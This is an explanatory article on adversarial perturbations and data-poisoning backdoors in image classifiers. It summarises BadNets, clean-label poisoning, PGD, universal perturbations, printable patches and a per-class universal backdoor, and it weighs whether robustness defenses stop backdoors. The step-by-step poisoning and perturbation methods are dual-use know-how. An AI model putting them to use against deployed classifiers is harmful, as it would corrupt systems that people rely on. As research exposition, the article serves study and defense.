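# Adversarial examples and poisoned backdoors, and why defenses against one often miss the other

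## Two ways to make a classifier output a chosen class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can make it return a particular wrong label by altering either the picture or the training data. In the first case, the attacker uses optimization against the trained model to find a small change to the picture, which is often enough to change the label. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. In the second case, the attacker tampers with the training data, which is called data poisoning, so that the model learns to output a certain class whenever a certain pattern appears in a picture. The learned rule is a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Either attack is targeted if the attacker aims for one particular class, called the target class, rather than any error.

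Many defenses exist against adversarial perturbations, but researchers disagree about whether they have any effect on backdoors. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a classifier chooses its outputs.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A modern classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. An image goes in as a list of pixel values, a probability for each class comes out, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The weights come from training. The training data are images $x_i$ paired with labels $y_i$, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does on each pair: the loss is near zero if the network gives the right label a high probability, and large if it gives it a low one. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ pairs small:

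$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The search uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a few randomly chosen examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then measures accuracy on images the network has not seen.

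The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. An attacker who computes perturbations holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the picture to raise or lower the loss. In the simplest case, a poisoner doesn't need this calculation and only changes some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ before the model is trained as usual.

### A stop sign with computed stickers

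Suppose an attacker wants a car's camera system to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this to a classifier that they had built themselves for 17 kinds of American road sign, and whose weights they therefore knew. The core of their method is a search for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

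$$\lambda\|\delta\|_p + J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y^*)$$

$f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y^*$ is the target class (Speed Limit 45), and $J$ is the loss measured against that target instead of the true label. The first term is the size of the change, weighted by $\lambda$. A real sign appears at many distances and angles, so the researchers averaged the loss over many photographs and synthetic variations. They also confined the change to patches that look like graffiti and added a penalty for colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

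The result was a set of black and white stickers. With these on a real stop sign, the classifier output Speed Limit 45 from all fifteen camera positions in the stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot out of a moving car. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. With a rougher, partly random crop, the success rate averaged 70%. A driving system also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts a finding by Lu and colleagues that the attack did not fool the sign detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues report that they later extended the method to one such detector.

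### A stop sign with a Post-it note

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, caused the same misreading with a pattern they did not have to compute. Their training set held 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied stop sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labeled the copies as speed limit signs and trained a network on the mixture. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. The rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower, so the trigger's appearance made little difference. On unaltered images, the three backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a routine accuracy check would probably not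 reveal the backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets became the standard poisoning backdoor, and researchers still use it as a baseline. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its four test attacks. The original BadNets attacker had more control over training than most later ones. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer outsourcing training to a dishonest company, which could change the learning settings or even write weights by hand. The attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) is more typical of later work. This attacker can slip altered examples into the training data, for instance by contributing to a crowdsourced collection, but cannot control how the victim trains.

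The weaker position is enough to implant a backdoor. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack using a normal training procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They implanted the backdoor with about 75 poisoned images, a poisoning rate (the altered share of the training set) of 0.15%.

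### The two attackers compared

| | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoor planted by data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The image that goes into the model | A small share of the training data, and later the image that goes into the model |
| What the attacker must know | The model's weights, or its answers to many queries, or a similar model to compute on | In the simplest attack nothing about the model, only what kind of data it will train on |
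| When the attacker does the work | After training, usually afresh for each image | Before training; afterwards it only remains to apply the trigger |
| Does one pattern serve every input? | Usually not; universal perturbations exist but tend to succeed less often | Yes |
| Can the attacker still choose the target class after training? | Yes | Not in the standard attack, where the poisoned labels fix it |

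The fourth row is less clear-cut than it looks. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe universal adversarial patches, which are single computed patterns that fool a clean model on many or all inputs, and compare them to a "ghost" backdoor that nobody planted. However, a universal patch has to be computed to fit the existing model, while a poisoner can choose any pattern and the model learns to respond to it in training. Simple patterns such as blocks of color therefore work well as triggers but poorly as adversarial perturbations, as *PNAct* (2025) also notes.

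### How large is a change?

Defenses against perturbations nearly always come with a limit on size, so it matters how one measures size. Image files commonly store each color value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, 3,072 numbers in all, and a perturbation $\delta$ is a list of 3,072 changes to them. Two measures dominate:

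$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. A defense's perturbation set is the set of changes it is meant to withstand, and its budget is the maximum size of those changes. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 color values change at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. Most people would hardly notice the difference. Papers still use this budget, including *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026).

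A BadNets-style trigger can be a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. If the corner was mid-gray before, the trigger changes 27 values by 0.5 each, about sixteen times the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its L2 length is about 2.6, compared with 1.7 for a perturbation that changes every value in the image by the full 8/255, so the two are fairly close in L2. A faint pattern spread over the whole image can fit within the L-infinity budget. Some triggers hardly suit either measure, such as natural accessories like glasses and slight geometric warps of the image, both of which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists.

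The poisoner can also vary the trigger's strength. Turner and colleagues trained models on a corner pattern so faint that it shifted pixel values by only 16 steps out of 255, then applied the pattern at full contrast when they used the models. Wherever the faint pattern had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast one succeeded almost always. A defense that promises protection only against changes up to a certain size doesn't promise protection against an attacker who makes larger ones.

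### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an image from another class and changes its label to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the yellow square to a photograph of an actual speed limit sign and keeps its correct label.

The second method attracts attackers because a person who looks through the data sees nothing wrong except a sticker on a sign. Mislabeled images are easier to catch. Turner and colleagues examined a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included around 20 of the poisoned ones, which were visibly mislabeled.

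But clean labels make the backdoor much harder to plant. A network can recognize a speed limit sign by its shape and numerals, so training creates little connection between the yellow square and the class. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images of the target class, and changed nothing else, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. They then borrowed from the other kind of attack. Before adding the trigger, they applied an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model, to make each image hard to classify by its real content. Its L2 size was at most 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 1.2 on the 0–1 scale, and the images still looked correctly labeled to a person. With only 75 of these images, the attack passed 50% success for half of the classes. During training, the loss on these images stayed high when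 the trigger was removed, which is good evidence that the network was classifying them by the trigger.

A backdoor attack can use adversarial perturbations to prepare the training images, while the trigger itself remains a plain pattern. This step is not essential, since *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also includes clean-label attacks that skip it and poison more images instead.

### Counting successes

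Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the target class, but studies differ in which inputs they count. Turner and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class. With a test set of 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, they would apply the trigger to the 900 images outside the target class, and if the model assigned 810 of these to the target class, the rate would be 90%. Without that exclusion, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% because it classifies the target-class images correctly. Corallo and colleagues also exclude every image that the model got wrong before they added the trigger, and Eykholt and colleagues did the same with their stickers. The two rules give similar figures when clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test images, is high. The figures can differ when a defense makes the model noticeably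 less accurate, as some defenses do.

### The claim in dispute

In 2017, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a cure for adversarial inputs, because neural networks are meant to pick out particular properties of an input and treat them specially. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) make a stronger claim in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, which presents a backdoor with a separate trigger for every class. They argue that backdoor triggers are not adversarial perturbations, so defenses that make a model robust to such perturbations "are ineffective at mitigating data poisoning backdoors". These defenses include training the model on perturbed images and proving that no small change can alter its answer. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether they work against backdoors.

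## A perturbation computed at inference time

An attacker who has never touched the training data can still obtain a pattern that works much like a backdoor trigger. The attacker computes it on the finished model, and the simplest version handles one image at a time. Given an image $x$ and a target class $y^*$, the attacker looks for the change

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y^*,\, \theta)$$

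This is the change within the budget $\epsilon$ that makes the target class most probable. Its size has a hard limit, whereas Eykholt and colleagues added the size to the loss as a penalty.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead raise the loss on the true label. This untargeted attack is easier but often less useful. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, has 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack there may only make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

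### One large step or many small ones

The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and keeps only the signs:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y^*, \theta)\big)$$

Every color value moves up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction lowers the loss on the target class. (The original version is untargeted, so it replaces $y^*$ with the true label and the minus sign with a plus.) Moving a value by less has no benefit, because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, and changing all of them uses no more of the budget than changing one.

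If the loss fell at a constant rate, this single step would be the best possible attack. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute it after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. The targeted version goes as follows:

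1. Add a random change within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the target-class loss with respect to every color value.
3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$, such as 1/255, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget. If a value was originally 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so 109 becomes 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the attack fails, start again from another random change.

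In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y^*, \theta))\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues had already used such a procedure without the random start. Their rule for the number of steps gives ten steps of 1/255 for a budget of 8/255. They targeted the class that the network considered least likely for each image, such as airplane for a picture of a dog. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the one-step untargeted method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget. Repeated steps toward the least likely class made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets. They counted all errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often the network output the target class.

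None of these methods guarantees success, and PGD could in principle miss a much more damaging change elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by restarting an untargeted PGD attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare exceptions. Researchers now commonly use PGD both to test defenses and to generate perturbed images for adversarial training.

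### A linear example

It may seem odd that a change of 3% per color value can overturn a classification. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let $g$ be the target class's score minus the score of the class currently in the lead. It is also a weighted sum:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose that every weight $w_i$ is either +0.05 or −0.05, and that the target class is 4 behind, so $g(x) = -4$. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change contributes only about 0.0016, but all of them push in the same direction:

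$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

The target class is now 0.8 ahead, and the label flips. If the attacker instead chose the signs at random, about half of the changes would cancel the other half, and the typical shift would be

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.09$$

To make up the 4 points with random signs, each value would typically have to change by about 1.4, which is more than the full range from black to white. Classifiers can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail against a much smaller computed change.

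A 3 × 3 patch is too small to fool this model. Changing its 27 values by 0.5 each can shift the score by at most 0.7, even with the best choice of colors. To succeed, the attacker would need to change 160 values by 0.5 each, which takes a patch of just over 7 × 7 pixels. A poisoner can instead use training to increase the weights on the original 27 values. If those weights averaged about 0.3 instead of 0.05, the 3 × 3 patch would be enough.

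It is less certain how well the example describes neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed it for a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, where gradient-sign changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks also behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its gradient-sign version generally lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network's output bends more often in the attack direction than in a random one. Small changes can therefore add up in a network too, but the example's assumption that they add up linearly probably doesn't hold. The bends also help explain why several small steps usually work better than one large one.

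### One perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far require a new computation for every image, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on all of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change the label of most images on a network that nobody has tampered with. They built the pattern from a sample of images. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would, then cut the total back to within the size limit.

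With a budget of 10/255 and a sample of 10,000 images, a single perturbation computed for each of six networks changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A sample of only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one of the networks on more than 30% of new photographs. The attacker could not choose the resulting labels, though. Most images ended up in a few dominant classes, which the researchers suspect take up large regions of the space of possible images.

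Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, adapted the method to a chosen class. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through the sample in random order:

1. If the network already assigns the image with the pattern to the target class, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, take one gradient step toward the target class.
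3. If the step brings the image into the target class, add it to the pattern and shrink the result to the size limit. If it doesn't, discard the step.
4. After each pass through the sample, measure the attack success rate. Stop when it reaches 100% or after a set number of passes.

On CIFAR-10, Hirano and Takemoto limited the universal perturbation's L2 length to 5% of an average image's, or about 1.4 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The model then classified more than 80% of test images as the target class. The rate was close to 100% for perturbations more than twice that length. The black-and-white BadNets corner pattern has an L2 length of about 2.6, so by this measure a universal perturbation can be smaller than a standard trigger and still work on most images. The rates are slightly inflated because they include images that already belonged to the target class.

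The attack was harder on ImageNet, where Hirano and Takemoto tried three target classes on three networks. With patterns that typically changed each color value by about 8 steps out of 255, the networks classified between 29% and 74% of test images as the target class. At about 10 steps, they classified 59% to 91% that way. Broccoli was consistently a harder target than golf ball or stone wall. Random patterns of the same magnitude succeeded less than 1% of the time. The computed patterns also seemed to contain shapes resembling the target object, which suggests that they rely partly on features the network had learned for ordinary recognition. All three networks are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, and newer networks may give different rates.

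An attacker can also train a second network to produce the pattern. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) did this and claimed the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet, with an average success rate of 52.0%. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) raised the average to 66.57% over ten randomly chosen classes, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. Success rates were well above chance in all of these experiments, but on ImageNet they were usually lower than a backdoor's.

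### Printable patches

It is hard to add a faint pattern to every pixel that a camera will record. It is much easier to put a sticker in front of the camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore gave up on small changes altogether and allowed any change within a limited area. They searched for the patch $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

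$A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or rescaling, to the patch and then pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. Averaging over many images, locations and transformations produces a patch that doesn't depend on any particular scene. The technique comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which applied it to printed pictures and 3D objects.

Brown and colleagues computed one patch jointly on five ImageNet networks, with "toaster" as the target class. They printed it on an ordinary color printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. One of the five networks classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence without the patch, and as a toaster with 99% confidence with it. They also computed patches on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth, pasting them digitally at random places on 400 images for each patch size. These patches worked much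 better than a photograph of a real toaster. The printed patch was less effective on an independent phone app, where it only worked if it filled a large part of the picture.

A patch is the computed perturbation that behaves most like a backdoor trigger. Someone can make it once and share it, and others can use it without knowing anything about the scene. Like a BadNets trigger, it falls outside the usual L-infinity budget, and Brown and colleagues warned that defenses against small perturbations might not stop it. If a defense with a budget of 8/255 fails to stop a bright-square trigger, it may do so only because the square is too large a change. The same defense could also fail against a computed patch on a clean model. A fair test of the claim by Schneider and colleagues that such defenses are ineffective against backdoors therefore needs triggers that fit within the budget.

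### Attacking without the weights

The methods above require the model's gradient, which an attacker cannot compute directly if the owner keeps the weights secret. One alternative is to estimate the gradient by querying the model. If a service returns class probabilities, the attacker can raise one color value slightly and use the change in the target class's probability to estimate one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every value would take 3,072 extra queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 on a typical ImageNet input, so practical attacks usually change many values at once and accept a rougher estimate.

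The other way is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights the attacker has, and hope that it transfers, which it often does. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs, or trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Universal perturbations transfer too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on one network that changed the labels of at least 53% of images on each of the five others, although for some other pairs of networks the figure was only around 40%.

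The choice of surrogate makes a large difference to an attack's success. In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa compared surrogates trained normally with surrogates trained adversarially, meaning on perturbed images with the correct labels. They used four small network designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each trained both ways, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

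| Surrogate's training | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinarily trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained networks but only 6 against ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same broad features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on fine textures that vary from one network to another. A perturbation that disrupts the shared features would then work on many networks.

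The result covers only untargeted attacks, so it shows how easily attackers can cause errors but not how easily they can make the model output a chosen class. The team also used a budget of only 2/255 for adversarial training, then attacked with changes eight times as large. Still, a developer who adversarially trains a model and publishes its weights may be giving attackers a better tool against other developers' models.

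### What a backdoor adds and what it costs

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) compares the two kinds of attack directly. In the paper's own attack, a programmer slips malicious code into the software that calculates the training loss, rather than poisoning the data or computing perturbations. During training, the code adds the trigger to copies of the images and causes the model to learn the target label for them. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

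Some researchers regard ordinary pixel-pattern backdoors as a weaker form of universal perturbation. Both make a model assign almost any image to a chosen class, but a universal perturbation works on an unmodified model, while a backdoor attacker must first change the model. This ranking holds if the attacker has access to the model or a good surrogate. Poisoning may well be easier for someone who can contribute images to a public collection but doesn't know who will train on them or what kind of network they will use.

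A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the image than most perturbations need. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made an ImageNet network output "hen" for 99% of images in which they had changed a single pixel, while its accuracy on normal images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. The 2020 generative method targeted the same class with a universal perturbation spread across the whole image, and it succeeded on 74.65% of images. The two experiments also differ in other respects.

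Some backdoors don't require the attacker to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a film-review classifier to label as positive any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood. It did so 98% of the time, including on scathing reviews by people who knew nothing of the attack. A backdoor can also switch a model to another task. One of their models read two-digit numbers correctly until a small mark appeared in the corner, and then output the sum of the digits, with about 95% accuracy. Another counted the faces in a photograph, but when the attacker turned off one pixel it identified which of four specific people was present, with 62% accuracy. Computed perturbations can also make a network perform a different task, but in the known example the perturbation covers nearly 90% of the image.

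Perturbations have some advantages over backdoors. They leave the choice of target class open, and they work even if the developer checked every training image. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor, but a perturbation computed on the old model may well transfer to the new one. A search for perturbations can also reveal a backdoor. In *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023), a universal perturbation of total size 4.49 was enough to reach the backdoor's target class on one backdoored model, while the other classes needed an average of 53.76.

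Despite these differences, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think both attacks exploit a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class, which the attacker finds in an adversarial attack and plants in a backdoor attack. They infer that a model that provably gives the same answer under every small change to its input must also resist any backdoor whose trigger is a small enough change. For such triggers, this contradicts the general claim by Schneider and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect no such protection when the trigger is a physical object or a name in a film review, and they did not test their argument on a certified model.

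## A poisoned ImageNet classifier that can be steered to any class

By poisoning 2,000 ImageNet images, Schneider and colleagues could make a classifier output almost any class, chosen after training. A poisoner normally has to choose the target class before the victim trains the model. Planting a separate backdoor for every class would avoid this, but standard attacks need hundreds of poisoned images per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, so this would mean altering more than a tenth of the data.

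Schneider and colleagues assume an attacker who can change images and labels in a dataset collected from the web, on which the victim then trains a model from scratch. The attacker never sees that model but can download a similar public classifier as a surrogate. The attack suits web data because the images an attacker can reach are likely to be scattered over many classes, and a universal backdoor can use all of them, while an ordinary backdoor can use only those in one class. Schneider and colleagues cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could realistically tamper with more than 0.15% of some web-scale datasets.

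### A code for every class

Each class has its own trigger, a pattern of 30 light or dark areas that works somewhat like a QR code. The attacker derives the pattern from the way the surrogate represents the class:

1. Run 25 images from each class through the surrogate and record their features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. Images that look alike to the network have similar features.
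2. Reduce each list of features to 30 numbers by linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the directions that best separate known groups.
3. Average the 30 numbers over the images in each class. Then average the results over all classes to get a center point.
4. Give each class a code of 30 bits. A bit is 1 if the class's average is above the center on that number, and 0 otherwise.
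5. Pick a random training image, add the pattern that displays the code of some class, and change the image's label to that class. Repeat this until every class has its share of poisoned images.

In step 2, the method looks for directions $w$ in the space of features that make this ratio large:

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

$S_B$ describes how far apart the class averages lie, and $S_W$ how much the images within a class vary around their own average. With $\mu_{y,i}$ for the average of class $y$ on the $i$-th of the 30 numbers, and $c_i$ for the center, the code in step 4 is

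$$b_i(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_{y,i} > c_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Schneider and colleagues displayed the code in two ways. The patch version is a grid of black and white 8 × 8 pixel squares in the top left corner that covers 3.8% of the image. The blend version divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and mixes one of two colors into each at 20% strength. To use the backdoor, the attacker looks up the code for the desired class and adds its pattern to any image.

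The code is designed to give similar classes similar triggers. Suppose it had only three bits, with 110 for huskies, 111 for malamutes and 001 for toasters. The network would learn from images poisoned with the husky code to connect the first two squares with features of sled dogs. The malamute trigger has the same first two squares, so the network would already have learned most of it. If every class had a random pattern instead, the network would have to memorize 1,000 unrelated patterns from a few examples each.

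### Success rates

Schneider and colleagues compared their codes with random patterns, one per class, of the same size and position. The success rates below are averages over all classes. The rates for 1,000 classes are for patches.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Poisoned images per class | Success with codes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
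| 1,000 | 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 (0.40%) | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 (0.22%) | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 (0.15%) | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

With 1,000 classes, a model unaffected by the trigger would have a success rate of 0.1%. The random patterns therefore had no effect with two images per class, while the codes worked most of the time.

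The advantage disappears when the attacker can poison more images. With eight per class, random patches worked every time and the codes slightly less often. Schneider and colleagues think 30 bits are too few to distinguish all the classes. Thirty bits allow over a billion codes, so the problem is presumably that closely related classes get identical or nearly identical ones. Longer codes should fix this, but the model would need more poisoned images to learn them.

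With 2,000 poisoned images, success rates for individual classes varied widely around the average. The median class had a success rate of 98%, but for at least one class the attack never worked. An attacker who wants a particular class is therefore likely, though not certain, to get it.

The network learned the codes gradually throughout training, but it learned the random patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. A developer who stopped training earlier might therefore have avoided the patch triggers by accident, but stopping early enough to avoid the codes would have made the model much less accurate. Accuracy on normal images would not have revealed either attack, since the backdoored models scored between 68.5% and 69.8% and a clean one scored 68.49%.

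The results for larger datasets are harder to interpret. The headline figure of 6,000 classes with 0.15% poisoning is correct, but the attack failed more than half the time at that scale. With two poisoned images per class, it did much worse than on 1,000 classes, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The larger experiments used a bigger network as the victim and CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, as the surrogate. On 1,000 classes, both were ResNet-18s, and the surrogate was already trained on ImageNet. An attacker may not always have a surrogate so similar to the victim.

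The blend was harder to learn than the patch. It succeeded 0.4% of the time with 2,000 poisoned images, 74.9% with 5,000, and 92.9% with 8,000. Random blends never succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

### One poisoned image is enough if other classes help

Schneider and colleagues tested whether poisoning some classes makes others more vulnerable. They poisoned one image in each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. With few poisoned images in the other classes, the attack on the 100 almost always failed. As the number grew, the success rate on those 100 classes rose to over 70%, an effect that did not appear with random patterns.

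Poisoned images in other classes can help even when those classes are few. In a second test, the team kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images, with 4,500 in the other classes. Spreading those 4,500 images over 900 classes, five in each, gave a success rate of 72.77% on the 100 thinly poisoned classes. Putting them into only 100 other classes, 45 in each, still gave 67.72%.

Inspecting the images in a few sensitive classes may not be enough for a developer to protect them. Each class may contain only one poisoned image among more than a thousand, and missing it could be enough for the attack to work. However, the experiment always left one poisoned image in each of the 100 classes, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could steer the classifier to a class with none. That seems possible in principle, because every class has a code even if none of its images are poisoned.

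### Other backdoors with a free choice of class

Schneider and colleagues describe their attack as the first to target every class by data poisoning. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) had already presented a backdoor that can target any class, but it requires an attacker who controls the training process and doesn't just poison the data. The attacker trains the classifier together with a second network, which takes an image and a target class and generates a faint trigger pattern for that combination. The pattern changes no color value by more than 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or about 13/255. The attack reached 100% success in several experiments on datasets smaller than ImageNet.

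Researchers have since tried to make universal backdoors harder to notice. Schneider and colleagues' triggers are visible and their poisoned images are mislabeled, so a careful inspector could find them. *SFIBA* (2025) proposes invisible triggers for every class, and *FFCBA* (2025) aims to cover every class while keeping the correct labels.

### How far the triggers move an image

How much a trigger changes an image depends on the pixels it covers, since a white square changes nothing on a white wall. On a mid-gray background, a black or white square changes each color value it covers by 0.5, as with the 3 × 3 sticker. If a trigger changes $k$ color values by $d$ each, the L2 length of the change is $d\sqrt{k}$.

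The ImageNet patch has 30 squares of 64 pixels with three color values each, which makes 5,760 values:

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{5760} \approx 38$$

The blend changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image. If its two colors are black and white, each value moves a fifth of the way from gray to one of them, or 0.1:

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{150528} \approx 39$$

The table compares them with the small BadNets-style sticker and with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the L2 length of a change that shifts every value by the full budget.

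| Trigger | Share of the image | Change per value | L2 length | L2 length of a full 8/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 sticker on a 32 × 32 image | 0.9% | 127/255 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Universal patch on ImageNet | 3.8% | 127/255 | 38 | 12 |
| Universal blend on ImageNet | 100% | 25/255 | 39 | 12 |

The universal patch exceeds the budget by as much as the sticker does, and the blend exceeds it by about three times. The blend can exceed it by more on real photographs, because mixing 20% black into a white area changes the pixel values there by 51/255.

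The estimate for the blend agrees fairly well with a measurement by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, which presents a fainter universal backdoor. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change per color value on the 0–255 scale, the ratio in decibels is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

so a higher number means a fainter trigger. They measured 19.3 decibels for the blend, which corresponds to a typical change of about 28/255.

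The ImageNet patch and the blend have almost the same L2 length, but the patch was far easier to plant with 2,000 poisoned images. A trigger's L2 length is therefore a poor guide to how easily a network will learn it. A high-contrast change in a fixed corner seems easier to learn than the same total change spread across the picture.

### Does it matter that triggers are not adversarial perturbations?

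Schneider and colleagues make their claim about adversarial defenses in their paper's discussion, and their only argument for it is that triggers aren't adversarial perturbations.

They did not test the claim. Their experiments covered four methods for removing a backdoor from a finished model:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on trusted images.
- Fine-pruning also removes parts of the network that stay inactive on trusted images.
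- Neural attention distillation makes the model imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself.
- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it.

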